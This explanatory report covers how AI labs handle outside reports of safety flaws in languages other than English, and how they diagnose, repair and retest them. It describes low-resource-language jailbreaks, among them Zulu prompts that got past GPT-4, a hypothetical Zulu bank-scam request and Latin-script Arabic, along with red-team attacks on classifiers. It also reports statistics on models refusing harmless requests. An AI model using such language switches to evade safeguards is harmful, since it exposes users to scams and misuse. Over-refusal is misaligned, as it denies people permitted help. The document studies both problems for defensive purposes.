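A public record could show attackers which flaws some developers have still not fixed in their models. The centre could withhold the details of dangerous jailbreaks until labs had fixed them, but it would then have to decide how long to wait for the slowest lab. It would also need enough staff to sort invalid reports from real ones.

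Of the three proposals, legal protection seems to have made the most progress. HackerOne, which helped write the paper, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. According to HackerOne (2026), companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to give researchers limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support them if someone else brings a claim. CyberScoop reports that the safe harbour is meant to cover both AI safety and security research.

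Companies can choose whether to adopt the safe harbour, which covers only AI systems they own or control. The maker of a Swahili health app built on another company's model could therefore authorise tests of the app but not of the model. HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic as a customer but does not name any company that had adopted the safe harbour. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty in May left the safe harbour field empty, so Anthropic may not have adopted it, or the record may have been incomplete.

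Adoption could be slow. HackerOne introduced a similar safe harbour for general security research in 2022. By May 2026, 171 of 590 programmes (29%) had adopted it, according to pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026). That count covers only programmes visible to one researcher's account, so it may not represent the whole platform.

The other two proposals show less sign of progress. In April 2025, the paper's authors were planning a prototype website for standard reports and discussing a pilot of the centre with possible partners. Anthropic's bounty rules from May 2026 mention neither a common form nor a coordination centre.

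### What confidentiality keeps from others

Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, either the finder or the company can ask to publish a report once it is closed. Individual programmes may add conditions. Anthropic, for example, requires written confirmation before finders tell anyone else.

Anthropic also promises never to stop people from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. If its rules applied to the clock error, the nurse could test Gemini and report the same mistake to Google, but she could not tell Google that Claude had made it too without Anthropic's agreement. Some non-disclosure agreements, such as the one for OpenAI's Bio Bounty, are stricter.

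Labs have more freedom than finders to share reports. Anthropic's rules let it pass report details to third parties as needed to fix a flaw. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* let it give an affected company the substance of a report without identifying the finder. But neither company promises to share reports, so another lab may never learn that its model probably has the same problem in Swahili.

People who speak the language may not hear about the flaw either. No study appears to have measured how much harm this causes. Secrecy is much harder to justify for some flaws than for others. Publishing a jailbreak for biological weapons could help an attacker, but telling Swahili speakers to check the times in medicine reminders would help patients and be of almost no use to an attacker.

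Labs could therefore decide separately whether to publish a method and whether to warn users. A short notice in Swahili could name the product and the problem without including any prompts. A lab that did not want to publish a notice could at least let the finder warn local clinics.

### AI-written reports

AI has made it easy to produce reports that look convincing but describe no real flaw, so some bounties have become stricter. In July, GitHub (2026) announced limits on newcomers to its public bounty to reduce low-effort and AI-generated reports. People without a good enough record on HackerOne may send up to four reports while they establish one.

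Google paused product reports to its open-source bounty on October 1, after what it called a significant rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. It expects to give an update in early 2027 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google had warned in March about reports of hallucinated bugs and trivial problems (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). heise online's *Due to AI* describes similar trouble at Nextcloud, a software company that suspended its bounty payments.

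These restrictions concern software flaws, but similar rules for language reports would probably exclude some of the people labs most need to hear from. A nurse who has noticed one error in Swahili has no record as a security researcher. If she had only four attempts, she would lose one if staff wrongly closed her report because they could not read it.

A preference for short reports could also cause problems. Google now prefers reports that contain only a way to reproduce the flaw and the files needed to check it, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. This works well for a bug that crashes a browser, but for the clock error, staff would get a Swahili request and a Swahili answer with no explanation of what was wrong.

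AI probably also helps people report real flaws, because someone who writes poor English can now produce a clear English report in minutes. No study appears to have measured this benefit. The rules generally allow people to use AI this way. GitHub welcomes findings made with AI if a person has verified them, and Anthropic reserves the right to close AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical. The nurse could write her report in Swahili, have a model translate it, and say that she did.

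She should still include the Swahili original and check the times in the translation. A model that confuses the Swahili and English clocks could make the same mistake when translating her report, changing "2 a.m." to "8 p.m." and making the chatbot's answer look correct.

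## Repairing a flaw and checking the repair in other languages

Once staff accept that a flaw is real, they have to find out which safeguard failed. Suppose ExampleChat, an invented chatbot, refuses in English to write a text message that impersonates a bank, but writes one in Zulu. The model may not have learned to refuse in Zulu, a safety classifier may have missed the message, or both may have happened. Retraining the model can change how it answers other requests, while adjusting a classifier leaves the model as it was, so a wrong diagnosis can lead staff to change the model needlessly.

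### Finding the layer that failed

To test the layers separately, as the Frontier Model Forum advises, staff would first send the Zulu requests to the model with its classifiers switched off. They would then run the same requests, and any harmful answers, through the classifiers alone.

| Bare model | Classifier | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Misses it | Both, starting with whichever is quicker |
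| Answers | Blocks it | The model, especially if some customers use it without the classifier |
| Refuses | Misses it | The classifier, since the model is the only protection |
| Refuses | Blocks it | Neither; check the product's standing instructions and the length of the original conversation |

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison of this kind for Anthropic's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The researchers tried a sample of red-teamers' prompts on several versions of Claude. About 16% succeeded on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding a classifier for inputs cut this to 2%, and adding another for outputs cut it to 0.5%, so almost all of the reduction came from the classifiers. A lab could repeat the comparison in Zulu to see which layer stops helping.

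Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the fault there. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found that harmful prompts in four African languages mostly kept less than 10% of the English refusal signal. A signal this weak points to a fault in the model's training.

Some flaws need a different kind of repair. A classifier would not catch the Swahili clock error in the previous section, because 2 a.m. is not forbidden content. The lab would have to teach the model how Swahili speakers tell the time.

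### Adding safety examples in the language

The most direct way to repair a model is to train it on harmful requests in Zulu paired with refusals, and on harmless requests paired with helpful answers. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested this on a large scale. The researchers turned 2,500 English requests into templates with blanks, translated the templates and filled the blanks with harmful or harmless details. This gave them matching examples in 44 languages.

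They trained small open models in two stages. The models first learned to imitate good answers, then learned from pairs of their own answers which one to prefer. The table shows the results before and after both stages. The safety tests used separate requests in 60 languages.

| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
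| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |

Harmful answers fell by more than 80% in all three models, but each model got somewhat worse at maths. The researchers suspect that the general training data they mixed in partly caused this, so better data might reduce the loss. Olmo also refused many more harmless requests. It refused 28.4% of them after the first stage, and the second stage reversed only part of the increase.

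Some of those refusals may have been right. Safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels they checked but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. The training may therefore also have taught the models to answer some requests that speakers consider harmful. A lab should have native speakers check both sets of examples before using them.

### Relying on transfer from other languages

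No lab can collect good examples in every language, so labs have to rely partly on safety training carrying over between languages. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, cite evidence that training against toxic text and bias transfers well but refusal training does not. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, however, models improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included. Training in dozens of languages may transfer much better than training in English alone.

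But refusal training only in English can do less damage to a model's other abilities than training across languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* scored the correctness of answers in English and five other widely used European languages. The standard 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 3.93 out of 5. It scored 3.95 after refusal training in English and 3.64 after balanced training across languages. A lab that chooses multilingual training therefore needs to check ordinary answers as well as refusals.

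Two newer methods need less data. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) transfers a model's own English safeguards to languages such as Javanese. It needs requests in those languages but no example answers, which are expensive to produce. The paper also reports gains in languages outside the training data. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) calculates a change to the model's weights from a few harmful and harmless examples, without retraining. Either method could suit a language in which the lab has a few reports but nobody to write hundreds of answers.

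### Translating messages before screening them

A lab can also leave the model unchanged and translate each message into English for an existing classifier to screen. If the translation passes, the model receives the original message. This takes no new training, but the lab has to pay to translate every message, and users wait slightly longer.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), from researchers at Meta and two universities, compared translating text before classifying it with classifying the original text. Translating first did better in 13 of 16 languages when the classifiers used on the original text had not been trained on similar data. It helped most in languages with plenty of data and good translation tools, so it may help least in the languages with the weakest safeguards.

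In six of seven comparisons in low-resource languages, a conventional classifier did better on the translated text than a large language model acting as judge. But these tests covered toxic language, and a polite request for a fake bank message contains no insults. A lab would have to measure separately whether translation helps catch such requests.

### Training a multilingual classifier

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), by the company Astroware, describes in unusual detail the data and computing needed to build a multilingual classifier. Astroware trained its classifier on about 1.2 million examples in 46 languages. Training took eight hours on two H100 chips for the smaller version and 31 hours for the larger one, which is little computing for an AI lab.

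Preparing the examples was harder. Astroware at first translated only the harmful ones, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin scripts as a sign of danger. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. Astroware then added translations of matching harmless examples. In one case, a translation model refused the task in Swahili, and its refusal entered the data as a harmless prompt. In an Amharic trial, the automatic checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks had found accurate, so Astroware switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

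The table shows the smaller version's errors by language group.

| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |

The last two rows probably describe only Thai and Hindi, because the overall averages match those of a 17-language public test that includes no other Southeast Asian or Indic language. If so, the results don't cover Tamil or Khmer.

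Astroware blames the high error rates in these two groups on a shortage of harmful training examples, which made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data. But the classifier did much better on Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the share was even lower, at 25.4%. The shortage therefore can't be the whole cause, and adding harmful examples might not solve the problem.

A lab can reduce the work by covering fewer languages. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built *LionGuard 2*, a small classifier for Singapore that uses OpenAI's existing text representations, so they didn't need to retrain a large model. It outperformed several commercial and open systems, and Singapore's government uses it, but it supports Tamil only partially. *CREST* (2025) instead aims to cover 100 languages by training on 13 widely used ones, chosen from groups of similar languages.

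Accuracy alone is a poor measure of these classifiers. If 10% of prompts are harmful, a classifier that flags nothing is 90% accurate. *SingGuard* (2026) found that several existing classifiers looked accurate outside English partly because they flagged too little.

### What Anthropic says about translated training data

Sharma and colleagues say they varied their classifiers' training examples in several ways, including translating them between languages, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. Using more kinds of variation generally made the classifiers harder to beat, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of translation. Their description does not name the languages, and they say they left out some details for security.

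In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the same method to train the next generation of classifiers. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness. The classifiers refused only 0.05% of real traffic. Both results combine all languages, so, like Fable 5.1's pooled scores, they could hide a serious problem in a less common language.

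### Repairs that work only on the reported case

Training a model on the reported wording of an attack may do little to stop other attacks. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained models on successful attacks and found that the improvement did not reliably carry over, for example from text to code. *How I Aligned Your Model* shows that a test can easily miss such gaps. Many of its templates produced harmful answers only with certain details filled in, so trying one set of details per template would have missed about half of the templates that could fail.

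Local details also expose different failures. When the researchers replaced generic details with local groups or events and kept the rest of the wording the same, models failed about equally often, but the two versions shared fewer than half of their failures. For the Zulu flaw, staff should therefore try the names of South African banks and mobile payment services as well as "your bank".

A repair may also miss other ways of writing the same language. Yong and colleagues describe a study in which models responded safely to Arabic in its standard script but not to Arabic typed in Latin letters, as many people write it online. Astroware told its translation models to write Hindi only in Devanagari, and none of its translated examples mixes languages. The company acknowledges that its classifier only partly covers Hinglish, an everyday mix of Hindi and English.

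### Refusing too much outside English

*How I Aligned Your Model* reports one test in which two open models each gave harmful answers to 0.4% of translated requests. Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5% of the matching harmless requests and GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8%, a difference that a lab would miss if it measured only harmful answers.

In 2024, OpenAI said GPT-4o might refuse too often in non-English voice chats and called this an active area of improvement. The main safety tests in the later GPT-6 Astra card do not show whether this improved. The best evidence of progress comes from outside OpenAI and concerns text rather than voice. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to several models in nine languages, with 400 answers in each. GPT-4o refused about 16 times in total, with six refusals in Swahili, eight in Zulu and none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 refused about twice across all nine languages.

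Excess refusals are not always worse outside English. *PowerBench* (2026) cites one study that found no clear difference between English and African languages in refusals of harmless prompts. In another study, a model refused some neutral prompts in English but none in Swahili. A lab should measure excess refusals in each language before trying to correct them.

### An acceptance test for the Zulu flaw

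Suppose the lab has retrained ExampleChat to refuse requests for fake bank messages in Zulu. Before release, the repair must pass a test in Zulu, its close relatives Xhosa and Swati, everyday Zulu mixed with English, and English itself.

Native speakers write 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests for each version. The harmful ones ask for different scams, with local names and varied wording. The harmless ones ask for closely related things, such as a genuine payment reminder or advice on spotting a fake message. The lab keeps these requests and any translations of them out of its training data, because otherwise the model could pass by recognising them.

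To pass, ExampleChat may give at most four harmful answers and refuse at most ten harmless requests in each version. If more than 20 answers in either set are unclear, the result does not count. A model that truly gives harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests has about a 3% chance of passing the harmful-request set in any one version. If the true rate is 0.5%, the model has about a 98% chance of passing that set in all five versions.

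Here are some invented results:

| Version | Harmful answers (limit 4) | Harmless requests refused (limit 10) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 1 | 6 | Pass |
| Xhosa | 2 | 22 | Fail |
| Swati | 9 | 5 | Fail |
| Zulu with English | 6 | 7 | Fail |
| English | 0 | 2 | Pass |

The repair works in the language of the original report but fails in three of the other four versions. In Xhosa, the model now refuses too many honest requests, so it needs more harmless examples. In Swati and mixed speech, it still writes too many scam messages. If the lab had combined the results, the repair would have passed, because the model gave harmful answers to only 1.8% of requests and refused only 4.2% of harmless ones overall. For this reason, Yong and colleagues recommend reporting the result for the worst language. In one comparison they discuss, the model Vicuna averaged 69.3 out of 100 for harmlessness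 but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

Native speakers would have to grade 2,000 answers. At one minute per answer and OpenTrain's rate of $22 an hour, this would cost about $730, or twice that with a second grader. The lab should test both the finished product and the model on its own, because a classifier in the product could hide a failed repair.

The lab should repeat the test at the next release, even if nobody has reported the flaw again. Sharma and colleagues recommend repeat tests because a new system can look better overall while becoming more vulnerable to one kind of attack. The same can happen with languages. Astroware's larger classifier had a better average score than its smaller one, but it missed 12.0% of harmful prompts in the Southeast Asian group, compared with 8.7% for the smaller one.

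### Tracing a repair back to a report

There is very little public evidence that an outsider's report led to a specific repair in a particular language. OpenAI says that red-teamers' findings on GPT-4o led to several new tests and sometimes to new training data, but it does not link a report about any one language to a particular change. The researchers who broke GPT-4's safeguards with Zulu in 2023 told OpenAI before publishing. Their method mostly fails on newer models, but the improvement could have come from better general training rather than from their report.

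Many labs disclose too little for anyone to look for such a link. Yong and colleagues found that, among 24 leading models with published reports, only five had reports describing both safety training and red teaming in several languages.

Anthropic has published this kind of history for other flaws. Cunningham and colleagues explain that further testing of the earlier classifiers revealed two kinds of attack, one that split a harmful request into pieces and one that disguised the answer. Anthropic responded with a classifier that checks the answer together with the request. Red-teamers then found about nine serious weaknesses per million attempts, down from 19.

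A lab could do the same for the Zulu flaw in a few lines of a system card. It would give the date of the report, the layer it repaired and the before-and-after results for all five versions, without printing any prompts. The person who reported the flaw could then see the lab had fixed it in Zulu, and Swati speakers would know their version still failed.
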